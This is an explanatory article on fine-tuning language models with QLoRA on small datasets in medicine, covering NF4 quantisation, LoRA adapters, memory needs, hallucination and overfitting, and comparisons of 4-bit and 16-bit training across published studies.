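# Fine-tuning language models with QLoRA on small datasets in medicine and other high-stakes fields

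## Adapting a language model with little data

QLoRA is a method for fine-tuning a large language model on a single graphics card. It stores the model's existing weights in a compressed 4-bit form and trains only a small set of added weights. Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model takes more than 780 GB of graphics memory. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model of that size in less than 48 GB. Hospitals have since used the method on their own records, sometimes with only a few hundred examples. Law firms and banks have similar reasons to use it, since they also hold confidential documents.

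### What training does to the weights

A language model reads text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The weights are the numbers in that computation, held in large matrices that multiply the input at each step. An 8-billion-parameter model has about eight billion weights.

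In pre-training, developers start with random weights, run the model over an enormous body of text, and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The finished model approximates the distribution of language in that text. Grammar and well-known facts recur so often that the model reproduces them reliably, but it has more trouble with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays.

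Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a far smaller set of examples, each an input paired with the wanted output. The base model is the model as it stands before this step, and it may already have had a round of training as a chat assistant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal of fine-tuning as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{Z}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

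where Φ stands for the weights, 𝒵 for the set of examples, *x* for an input, *y* for its wanted output, and *y*ₜ for the output's token number *t*. The negative of each logarithm is the next-token loss. If the model gives the wanted token a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. Training lowers the total by making each token of the example answer more probable, given the question and the part of the answer that precedes it.

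The training formula does not measure whether an answer is true. Suppose a clinician's example answer reads "continue apixaban for six months", and the discharge summary in the prompt names the drug but gives no duration. Training raises the probability of "six" by the same rule as the probability of "apixaban", although the model could copy the drug from the summary and could only guess the duration. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a factual example therefore trains the model both to answer in a certain way and to make a claim that the base model may have no means of producing. The examples also set how much detail an answer contains and how confident it sounds. Training on a thousand confident answers will teach the model to sound confident, even on questions where the base model lacks the fact. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage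 Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that learning new facts through fine-tuning is associated with more errors about facts the model already had.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in a model. LoRA (Hu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to those weights. *DocTalk* (Gohar, Mozumder and colleagues, 2026) applied LoRA to six medical and general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training well under 1% of the weights.

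Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a few allowed values (sixteen for 4 bits). QLoRA, introduced in 2023, trains a LoRA adapter on top of a base model stored in 4 bits.

### Four ways a tuned model can go wrong

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the source does not support. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In clinical work, a model's output is often judged against the document it was given. If that document never mentions diabetes and the model lists it, that is a hallucination even if the patient has diabetes.

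Studies define hallucination differently, which matters when comparing their rates. Becker and colleagues count claims that contradict real-world facts. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026), which extracted stroke data from the notes of a Korean emergency department, counts only values with no support in the note. By this narrower definition, hallucinations made up only 9% of the errors that reviewers found. Most of the rest came from ambiguous descriptions and phrases about time, such as hypertension "diagnosed several years ago". Classifying these errors separately from hallucinations does not help a clinician who relies on the output.

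A model overfits when it improves on its training examples but does no better, or does worse, on new ones. A model that has seen the same warfarin answer ten times may reproduce it perfectly and then give the same dose for a patient who needs a different one. The usual precaution is to hold some examples back from training and watch the loss on them. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) held back 122 of their 622 notes from Japanese clinics, leaving only 500 for training.

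A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that its probabilities "can be interpreted as accurate confidences in its own predictions" (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, 2023). Of a hundred answers at 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct; if only seventy are, the model is overconfident. A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. For example, it can assign a 30% probability to a particular dose, be right 30% of the time, and state the dose without qualification.

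Forgetting occurs when fine-tuning causes a model to lose knowledge or skills that the base model had. For example, a model might correctly name a dangerous drug interaction before training on discharge questions and miss it afterwards. A test with only discharge questions would not detect this loss.

### Why institutions train their own models, and on so little

Hospital studies most often give privacy as the reason for training a model locally. Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, worked in the radiation oncology department of the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, where European data protection law covers patient records. Using a commercial model would have meant sending those records to an outside company, so they trained open-weight models from Meta's Llama family inside the hospital. Kim and colleagues did the same in Seoul for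 the same reason.

Storing model weights in 4 bits helps training fit on local hardware. In the Seoul study, it shrank the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from about 16 GB to 4 GB, small enough to train on one Apple workstation in roughly six hours. Yoshihara and colleagues tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on a single professional graphics card. Anantharajan, Loganathan and colleagues (2026), in *PharmAI*, used the smallest hardware, a laptop with 6 GB of graphics memory, to tune models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

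A model also has to adapt to local usage. The Seoul notes mix Korean and English, and "CA" in them can mean cancer or cardiac arrest. The Erlangen letters follow a house style that a general model is unlikely to have learned. When an untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarised cases at Erlangen, some of its text had nothing to do with the patient. After tuning on local examples, its score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.099 to 0.234. Word overlap is weak evidence of medical accuracy, but the increase does show that the model's writing moved closer to the local style.

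A tuned model is not necessarily more accurate than a commercial one. In the Japanese study, the tuned 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.906 on F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented items), against 0.875 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from October 2024 that worked from examples in its prompt. The difference was within statistical noise. Tuning would give the clinics comparable performance in a closed environment.

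Data is scarce because someone qualified has to write or check every example. Yoshihara and colleagues had 2,020 candidate notes, but the cost of physicians' time limited them to 802. The notes they left out came from much younger patients, with a median age of 3 against 15, so the dataset was skewed as well as small. Rare findings make the shortage worse. Among the 622 training notes, enlarged tonsils appeared once, loss or change of smell once, and chest pain three times. A model can hardly learn how doctors generally describe a finding from a single positive example, and an evaluation set a quarter the size of the training set is hardly large enough to test whether it did.

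Some teams avoid the cost of writing examples by having another model generate them. Anantharajan and colleagues generated theirs from four textbooks, then checked a sample of 50 by hand and judged 88% of the answers fully accurate. The other 12% were partly or wholly wrong, and next-token loss would train the model on such errors just as it would on correct answers.

Most of the published datasets in the table have fewer than about 1,500 examples. The table includes one dataset from outside medicine, from *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026), because that paper used QLoRA on a set of question-and-answer pairs of typical size.

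| Study | Task | Examples | Parameters of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Extracting stroke data from notes | 450 records | 8 billion |
| Gohar and colleagues | Answering questions on discharge summaries | 500 pairs, including any kept for testing | 7–8 billion |
| Hou and colleagues | Summarising cancer cases | 560 cases | 8 and 13 billion |
| Yoshihara and colleagues | Extracting symptoms and vaccinations | 622 notes | 2 and 27 billion |
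| Porwal and colleagues | Answering questions on software documentation | 1,260 pairs | 7 billion |
| Anantharajan and colleagues | Answering pharmacy questions | 1,506 pairs | 1–1.7 billion |

Hou and colleagues also had an unusually large set of 14,479 physician letters, because the hospital had been writing them since 2010 and nobody needed to label them. When experts must produce the answers, a dataset usually has a few hundred to a little over a thousand examples, which may not be enough by itself. After training on 450 records that two clinicians had verified, the Seoul model extracted values with 64.9% accuracy. Automatic rules, a second look at the source text and human review of a quarter of the records raised accuracy to 97.0%.

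### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital wants its staff to be able to ask questions about a patient's discharge summary, such as which anticoagulant the patient went home on, who arranges the follow-up scan, or whether anyone stopped the old blood-pressure tablets. It has an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Its clinicians have written 1,000 answers in the hospital's preferred format. At ten minutes an answer, this took them about 170 hours, and they will not be able to write another 1,000 soon.

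The real study closest to this invented one is by Gohar and colleagues, who used 500 question-and-answer pairs on American discharge summaries and had a medical expert review each pair. *An Edge–Cloud Collaborative ECG-Assisted Diagnostic System* describes an 8-billion-parameter model running in 4 bits on a 16 GB consumer graphics card. Training takes more memory. Hou and colleagues used about 23 GB to train a model of the same size on inputs of up to 2,000 tokens. The invented hospital can therefore train its model on its hardware, but with little memory to spare if its summaries are long.

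### Three causes to keep apart

If the hospital's tuned model begins to state wrong doses, the cause could be any of three differences from the original 16-bit model. The 4-bit storage rounded every original weight, which may have damaged the model before training began. The low-rank adapter restricts the kind of change that training can make, and that change affects every later answer, on any subject. The small dataset may have led to overfitting, or taught the model to supply doses that the summaries did not contain. These problems need different remedies. For example, buying a larger card to run the model in 16 bits would avoid the rounding but would not stop the model from supplying unsupported doses, which may require more careful training answers from the clinicians.

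Separating the causes requires comparisons that change one thing at a time, and such comparisons exist for storage precision. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), a study of medical questions in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, tests its best model before and after tuning, each time in both 4-bit and 16-bit form. The gap between the two untuned versions measures the effect of rounding alone, while the gap between untuned and tuned versions at the same precision measures the combined effect of the adapter and the data. *For clinical data extraction, QLoRA attains accuracy close to LoRA* varies the storage precision during training, with the same 8-billion-parameter model and an adapter in both arms.

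Both studies had plenty of data, though, with about 35,000 training examples in one and 54,000 clinical summaries in the other. They give good reason to think that 4-bit storage need not reduce accuracy much, but they cannot show how well the same method works with 1,000 examples.

The adapter's effect is harder to isolate because the natural comparison is to train all the weights on the same data, and the institutions that use QLoRA usually lack the memory for that. Yoshihara and colleagues trained every weight of a 2-billion-parameter model and used QLoRA for a 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model did better, but the two also differed in size and storage, so the result is weak evidence about adapters. Isolating the dataset's effect would require keeping the model, storage and adapter fixed and varying only the number or kind of examples. The two Erlangen datasets, 560 cases and 14,479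 letters, don't provide this comparison because they differ in task as well as size.

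## How QLoRA works

Before QLoRA, compressed models could answer questions but failed during training. Dettmers and colleagues found a way to pass gradients through the compressed weights, which stay fixed, to train a LoRA adapter kept in 16 bits.

### Rounding a block of weights

Four bits can label only 16 different values. To make the most of them, QLoRA cuts each weight matrix into blocks of 64 weights and gives each block its own scale. The software finds the largest absolute value in the block, *M*, and divides every weight by it, so that all 64 lie between −1 and 1. It then records, for each weight, the position of the nearest entry in a fixed list of values *q*₁ to *q*₁₆:

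$$M=\max_i |w_i|, \qquad c_i=\arg\min_j \left|\,q_j-\frac{w_i}{M}\right|, \qquad \hat w_i = M\,q_{c_i}$$

Only the 4-bit positions *c*ᵢ and the scale *M* stay in memory. The last formula uses them to compute an approximate weight whenever the model uses that weight. The fixed list is called NF4, for 4-bit NormalFloat. To four decimals, its values are −1, −0.6962, −0.5251, −0.3949, −0.2844, −0.1848, −0.0911, 0, 0.0796, 0.1609, 0.2461, 0.3379, 0.4407, 0.5626, 0.7230 and 1.

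Suppose a block contains the four made-up weights below, and that 0.080 is the largest absolute value among all 64.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.080 | Nearest NF4 value | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.0800 | 0 |
| −0.050 | −0.625 | −0.6962 | −0.0557 | −0.0057 |
| 0.012 | 0.150 | 0.1609 | 0.0129 | +0.0009 |
| 0.002 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | −0.0020 |

The weight of −0.050 has the largest error because the allowed values are further apart towards the ends of the list. The smallest weight becomes zero, as does any weight in this block between about −0.0036 and 0.0032. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, in which errors of opposite sign partly cancel, so the outputs usually change by less than the individual errors might suggest.

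Because the weights in a block share one scale, a single large weight can distort the rest. If one of the other 60 weights were 0.8, the same procedure would turn 0.080 into 0.064, −0.050 into −0.073, and both of the smaller weights into zero. An outlier like this would distort all 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix if they shared one scale, but with blocks of 64 it affects only the other 63 weights in its block.

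### Where the sixteen values come from

The weights of a trained model roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero. Dettmers and colleagues tested each unit's weights for normality in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. About 7.5% of the units failed the test, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Since most weights are small, it makes sense to place more of the 16 values near zero.

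NF4 does this with quantiles. A quantile is the point below which a given share of a distribution lies. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, sets out the calculation as the published code performs it:

1. Set δ = ½(1/32 + 1/30), which is about 0.0323.
2. Take eight evenly spaced probabilities from δ to 0.5, and nine from 0.5 to 1 − δ.
3. Find the point on the standard normal curve that matches each probability. The probability 0.5 occurs in both groups and gives zero, so drop one of the two zeros.
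4. Divide all 16 points by the largest, 1.848, so that the list runs from −1 to 1.

The second probability in the lower group, for example, is 0.0991. A standard normal variable falls below −1.287 with that probability, and dividing −1.287 by 1.848 gives −0.696, the second value in the list.

The list has seven negative values and eight positive ones because Dettmers and colleagues wanted it to include an exact zero, so that padding and other zero-valued entries are represented without error. Sixteen values placed symmetrically would have eight on each side and no zero. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) points out that including −1 and 1 lets the largest weight of each block keep its full 16-bit precision. Yoshida found that forcing −1, 0 and 1 into a list increases the average rounding error, yet the quantised models perform badly without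 them, for reasons he leaves open.

NF4's 16 values represent unequal shares of the weights. Yoshida counted the values in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model and found shares between 2% and 9%. The shares differ because dividing by the block's maximum changes the distribution, by an amount that depends on the block size. The 2023 paper calls NF4 "information theoretically optimal" on the mistaken grounds that each value represents an equal share, or 6.25%. Equal shares also turn out to be a poor goal, since lists of values that achieve them did much worse in Yoshida's preliminary tests. A list built to reduce the average error performed about as well as NF4 at the usual block size of 64, and had an advantage mainly with blocks of thousands of weights.

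The case for NF4 is empirical. Dettmers and colleagues compared 4-bit formats by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (the exponential of its average next-token loss). Across models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, mean perplexity was 34.34 with evenly spaced values, 29.48 with the better of two 4-bit floating-point formats, and 27.41 with NF4.

### Compressing the scales

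Each block's scale takes 32 bits. Spread over 64 weights, that adds 0.5 bits to the 4 bits that each weight already needs. Double quantisation reduces this overhead by compressing the scales as well. Since the scales are all positive, the software first subtracts their mean. It then stores each one in 8 bits, with a single 32-bit constant for every 256 scales:

$$\frac{8}{64}+\frac{32}{64\times 256}\approx 0.127 \text{ bits per weight}$$

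Each weight then takes up 4.127 bits in total. This saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model and under 0.4 GB on the invented hospital's 8-billion-parameter model. Rounding the scales makes the largest weight in each block slightly inexact, but Dettmers and colleagues saw no loss of performance from it.

### Training an adapter on frozen weights

A layer of the model multiplies its input **X** by a weight matrix **W** to give an output **Y**. With a LoRA adapter, made of the matrices **L**₁ and **L**₂, the output becomes

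$$\mathbf{Y}=\mathbf{X}\left(\mathbf{W}+s\,\mathbf{L}_1\mathbf{L}_2\right)$$

**W** has *h* rows and *o* columns, **L**₁ has *h* rows and *r* columns, and **L**₂ has *r* rows and *o* columns. The number *r* is the rank, and *s* is a fixed scale factor. Hu and colleagues set one of the two small matrices to zero at the start of training, so the adapter doesn't change the model's output at first.

If **W** is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, **L**₁ and **L**₂ have 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% as many as **W**. Having fewer weights restricts the changes the adapter can make, because every row of **L**₁**L**₂ is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows, those of **L**₂. Full fine-tuning could change each of the 4,096 rows of **W** independently.

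QLoRA leaves the adapter as it is and replaces **W** with its compressed form:

$$\mathbf{Y}=\mathbf{X}\left(\mathrm{dequant}(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{NF4}})+s\,\mathbf{L}_1\mathbf{L}_2\right)$$

The function "dequant" first restores the scales and then the weights. Each time the graphics card reaches a layer, it expands that layer's weights from 4 bits to 16 and multiplies with the expanded copy, which it needs only for that step. Storing the weights in 4 bits saves memory, but expanding them makes the computation slower. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, timed five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and found that 16-bit LoRA trained 17% to 42% faster than QLoRA.

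To work out how to change the adapter, the software then computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each adapter weight would affect the loss. An adapter in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it, so the calculation runs backwards through those layers and expands their 4-bit weights again on the way. The software computes no gradients for the 4-bit weights, and training changes only **L**₁ and **L**₂.

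The adapter therefore learns with the rounding errors present and can correct for some of their effects. Dettmers and colleagues suggest that this may recover all of the performance lost to rounding. The adapter cannot restore the original weights, since 131,072 numbers cannot hold separate corrections for 16.8 million weights. Training also selects only for corrections that lower the loss on the training examples. If the hospital's examples are all about discharge summaries, there is no reason to expect the adapter to correct rounding errors that affect only answers about paediatric dosing.

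### How much memory the hospital needs

The figure of more than 780 GB for fully fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model works out to about 12 bytes per weight. That matches the expected 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimiser, Adam, uses those 8 bytes to store two running averages for every weight it trains.

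By the same arithmetic, if the hospital's model has the layer sizes of Llama 3 8B, a rank-16 adapter on every linear layer has about 42 million weights, which take roughly 0.5 GB at 12 bytes each.

| Method | Base weights | Everything else that grows with the number of trained weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| 16-bit LoRA | 16 GB | 0.5 GB | 16.5 GB |
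| QLoRA | 4.1 GB | 0.5 GB | 4.6 GB |

Measurements suggest that the QLoRA estimate is too low. Dettmers and colleagues report 5,048 MB for a 7-billion-parameter base model in 4 bits, but 4.127 bits per weight would give only 3.6 GB. Part of the gap probably comes from layers that the software leaves uncompressed, such as the output layer, which Islam kept in 16 bits. Scaling the measured figure up to 8 billion parameters gives 5.8 GB, so the hospital should allow about 6 GB for the base model.

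The table also leaves out the intermediate results stored for the backward calculation, which take up more memory when the software processes longer texts or more texts at once. In the 2023 measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter weights took 26 MB and the gradients of their inputs took 567 MB, even with one text at a time. Gradient checkpointing, which discards most intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, cut the 567 MB to an average of 18 MB per text. The hospital would therefore save very little memory by using a smaller adapter, but a lot by shortening its inputs.

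Islam's measurements include all of these uses of memory. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on batches of six texts, each up to 600 tokens long, used a peak of 19.06 GiB with 16-bit LoRA and 10.04 GiB with QLoRA. On a 24 GB card, the hospital might just have room for 16-bit LoRA if its discharge summaries were short. For summaries of several thousand tokens, it will probably need the 9 GiB that QLoRA frees.

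An unusually long summary can still push memory use past the limit and stop the run. Paged optimisers are meant to prevent this by moving the optimiser's running averages to the computer's ordinary memory when the card runs out, then bringing them back to update the adapter. Dettmers and colleagues describe paging as critical for training a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card and a 65-billion-parameter model on a 48 GB card. They found no slowdown for the larger model at a batch size of 16, but published no detailed measurements because the long texts that trigger paging are rare. The running averages for the hospital's adapter take up only about 0.3 GB, so moving them would free enough memory for a slight overrun but not for a summary that is far too long.

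### The original evidence that 4 bits are enough

Dettmers and colleagues tested whether QLoRA is less accurate than 16-bit LoRA by training LLaMA models of four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, on two large instruction datasets, Alpaca and FLAN v2. They scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law and medicine. The reported mean score was 53.0 with the base model in 16 bits, 53.1 in NF4 and 52.2 in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, though the eight NF4 scores in the paper average 53.0. NF4 and FP4 use the same number of bits, so the difference of nearly a point comes from which 16 values each format can represent.

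In the eight individual comparisons behind these averages, NF4 ranged from 1.3 points below 16-bit LoRA to 1.4 points above it. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether those gaps reflect real differences between the models or chance.

The paper also claims that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning, but it tests this directly only in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, QLoRA matched full fine-tuning. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, adapters did so only when the team put them on every linear layer, which is a choice made when setting up the training run. For an 11-billion-parameter model, the paper lists scores of 60.7 for 16-bit LoRA and 60.9 for QLoRA, against 62.0 for full fine-tuning, a result the team did not replicate. If this shortfall is real, it comes from the adapter and not from the 4-bit storage.

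The QLoRA team also trained the same base models on eight different datasets and gave them all the MMLU test. The untuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 46.9. It scored 51.4 after training on FLAN v2, but 33.3 after training on Self-Instruct, a set of about 82,000 examples generated by an earlier language model. Random guessing would give 25. At 65 billion parameters, seven of the eight datasets lowered the model's MMLU score.

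The storage format and adapter were the same throughout, so the 18-point spread in scores at 13 billion parameters must come mainly from the data. That spread is about twenty times the gap between NF4 and FP4. Dataset size explains little of it, since varying three of the datasets between 50,000 and 150,000 examples changed the average score by less than a point.

The best training data depends on what the model is for. Training on FLAN v2 gave the best MMLU scores, but the resulting 65-billion-parameter model was a poor chatbot. When GPT-4 judged answers to 80 open-ended prompts, it gave the model 48% of ChatGPT's score. The same base model trained on 9,209 human-written conversations reached 99% of ChatGPT's score, despite a lower MMLU score. A hospital that chose its training data by MMLU could get a model that passes exams but writes poor answers to clinicians.

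### Later comparisons with 16-bit LoRA

The most useful repeated runs come from Islam's study, which trained models on 170,000 commonsense questions and averaged their accuracy over eight tests. Most of the repeated runs used QLoRA.

| Model | Parameters | 16-bit LoRA (runs) | QLoRA (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 1.4 billion | 74.8 (1) | 74.7 (6) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 73.1 (1) | 71.9 (3) |
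| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 84.0 (3) | 83.3 (3) |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 87.3 (3) | 87.0 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 89.0 (1) | 88.8 (3) |

QLoRA scored lower on all five models, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Several of these gaps could be due to chance, but QLoRA scoring lower every time suggests that 4-bit storage slightly lowers scores on this task. On school mathematics problems, where Islam ran each method once on the 7-billion-parameter model, QLoRA scored 84.9 and 16-bit LoRA 84.8.

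Islam's repeated runs also show that a single run is weak evidence. Researchers usually repeat an experiment with different random seeds, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Islam ran a variant of QLoRA three times with the same seed, and the results varied as much as those from six different seeds, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. On Llama 3.2 1B, the variant scored 1.1 points higher than ordinary QLoRA in the first run, but only 0.3 points higher on average over three runs.

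The closest comparison to the hospital's work is *For clinical data extraction, QLoRA attains accuracy close to LoRA*, in which a team at Massachusetts General Hospital trained Llama 3.1 8B to extract 13 kinds of information, such as diagnoses and laboratory values, from published case summaries. LoRA improved scores by 10 to 20 points over the base model and QLoRA by 8 to 14, which left QLoRA 2 to 4 points behind. QLoRA cut peak memory from about 35 GB to 24 GB. Training took 43 hours with QLoRA and 29 with LoRA, but QLoRA ran on two graphics cards and LoRA on four, so QLoRA's slower arithmetic may not explain all of the difference.

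This gap is larger than Islam's, but its cause is hard to identify. The team ran each method once. It also trained the QLoRA adapter on a 4-bit base, then merged it into a 16-bit base before testing. The adapter had been trained with 4-bit rounding errors that the 16-bit base didn't have, and this mismatch could account for some of the lost points.

Two other studies found no disadvantage for 4-bit storage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts instead of giving it example answers to copy. NF4 and 16-bit LoRA performed about equally well on five benchmarks. On problems from a mathematics competition, averaged over four seeds, NF4 scored 52.5% and 16-bit LoRA scored 50.0% (standard deviation 8.5 points).

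The second study, *How Small Can You Go?* (Rathor and Azzam, 2026), trained a tiny model of 60 million parameters on 5,000 examples of turning questions into database queries. Over three seeds, QLoRA got 52.5% exactly right and 16-bit LoRA of the same rank got 49.1%, a gap within the spread between seeds. Training all the weights reached 70.3%. Using an adapter therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while 4-bit storage had no measurable effect. The loss from the adapter may be overstated, because all the methods used the same learning rate and the adapters covered only some of the layers. Still, when QLoRA gives disappointing results, the cause may be the adapter rather than the 4-bit storage.

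Annareddy, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding*, appear to have made this mistake. Their models assigned billing codes to synthetic dental notes. The QLoRA model got the full set of codes right for 39% of notes and the 16-bit LoRA model for 79%, and they suggest that "aggressive 4-bit quantization" contributed to the difference. But the QLoRA model started from TinyLlama and the LoRA model from phi-1.5. The adapter ranks (64 and 8) and batch sizes also differed. The 40-point gap therefore can't be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost to 4-bit storage, and the controlled comparisons make it very unlikely that storage explains most of the gap.

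The controlled studies suggest that training with NF4 lowers accuracy by between zero and a few points. That loss is worth accepting for a hospital whose alternative is a much smaller model or no training at all.

### What average accuracy does not measure

Two models can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared models before and after quantisation and found that about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, although one might expect random damage to do more harm than good. The paper's explanation is that a model's top answer tends to lead by a wider margin when it is correct, so correct answers seldom change. Wrong answers change more often, and the new answer is correct slightly more often than chance would predict.

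Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4 turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 70%, but at least 60 answers are different. If clinicians had tested the 16-bit version on questions about anticoagulants and found it reliable, they would still have to test the 4-bit version.

Rounding probably shifts a model's predictions most at tokens where several continuations were already plausible, according to evidence cited in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026). The paper also tests whether disagreement between two quantised copies of a model can signal that an answer is wrong.

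These studies rounded the weights of models that had already been trained. Comparing QLoRA with LoRA involves two separate training runs, and even two runs of the same method will disagree on some questions. A fair test would first count how many answers differ between two 16-bit LoRA runs, then check whether more differ between a QLoRA run and a 16-bit LoRA run. The training comparisons above report scores but not this count.

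Methods that score the same on one test can also differ on another. In *Encoding Invisible Causation for Bridge Diagnostic Agents* (2026), which trained models to diagnose faults in bridges, LoRA and QLoRA both scored 87.07% on a test set of 116 samples. On 100 more varied inputs, QLoRA scored 47% and LoRA 34%. The paper suggests that rounding noise discouraged the model from fitting its training data too closely. That is possible, but with 100 inputs, a 13-point gap could also be luck. The drop of at least 40 points for both methods is much clearer, and it could not have been predicted from the first test's scores.

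Multiple-choice accuracy also does not measure how a model behaves when it writes freely. Dettmers and colleagues noticed that their best chatbot answered common factual questions correctly but was unreliable on obscure ones, though just as confident. When asked for the birth year of the singer who popularised a certain song, it named the wrong singer and gave his birth year. The team did not ask a 16-bit LoRA version the same questions, so the example cannot show whether 4-bit storage contributed. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) found that some 4-bit models kept their multiple-choice accuracy but gave worse open-ended answers or became worse at refusing harmful requests.

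Dataset size is another gap, since even Rathor and Azzam's 5,000 examples are five times what the hospital has. Twagirayezu and Mitra came closer, training rank-16 adapters on five 4-bit medical and general models with 1,000 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions. Their models used GPTQ instead of NF4. Accuracy on new MedQA questions fell in four of the five models, even though they had just trained on the same kind of question. On a second medical exam, four of the five improved. The study had no 16-bit LoRA version trained on the same questions, so the fall could have come from the 4-bit storage, the adapter or the data.

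## Deciding between prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

QLoRA makes fine-tuning affordable for a hospital, but better instructions in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, sometimes solve the same problem in an afternoon. Retrieval finds documents relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt, which can supply information the model never learned. The right choice depends mostly on what the model lacks, and reading its wrong answers is the quickest way to find out.

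The invented hospital's clinicians could ask the untuned model a hundred questions about discharge summaries and sort the failures into four groups.

| Example of a failure | What the model lacks | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The right drug, buried in three paragraphs of general advice | The hospital's format | Instructions and examples in the prompt, then fine-tuning |
| "CA" labelled as cancer in a note about a cardiac arrest | A labelling skill | Examples in the prompt, then fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled notes |
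| "Six months" of apixaban, when the summary gives no duration | Faithful use of the supplied text | An instruction to say when the summary gives no answer, then fine-tuning on examples that do so |
| A dosing rule that the hospital has since changed | Facts | Retrieval |

Prompting takes a few hours and no training, but the model has to process the instructions and examples again with every question. Three example summaries of 2,000 tokens each would add 6,000 tokens to every prompt.

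Retrieval needs a searchable store of documents and someone to keep it current, and it fails when the search returns the wrong passage. But it lets a hospital change a dosing rule by replacing one document, and staff can check an answer against the retrieved passage.

Fine-tuning has already taken the invented hospital about 170 hours of writing. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so switching to a better base model means training and testing again. Facts are hard to add by fine-tuning, and any that change after training stay wrong until the hospital trains again. The main benefit of fine-tuning is consistency. The model can learn a format or a labelling rule from hundreds of examples, far more than usually fit in a prompt, and afterwards it needs few or no examples in the prompt.

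### Medical models against their own base models

A hospital could also download a model that someone else has already trained on medical text. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models are better than the general models they came from. It compared ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each against its own base model. Their developers had mostly used biomedical papers, clinical guidelines or medical questions for the extra training. Eight of the tests used clinical notes, with questions such as whether a patient has diabetes or what an ambiguous abbreviation stands for.

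For each model and test, the team tried 110 prompts, combining 11 question layouts with 10 sets of three worked examples, and kept the prompt that scored best on a separate set of questions. To account for luck in the choice of test questions, it randomly redrew the test set from the original questions 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap between the two models each time. It counted the comparison as a tie if the middle 95% of those gaps included zero.

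On clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 8 of 30 comparisons, tied 5 and lost 17.

Without these controls, the medical models look much better. When Clinical-Camel-70B and its base model both used the prompt that worked best for Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel won 54.5% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none. When the base model used its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won none and lost 36.4%. Apart from the choice of examples, the two models' best prompts for one of these tests differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

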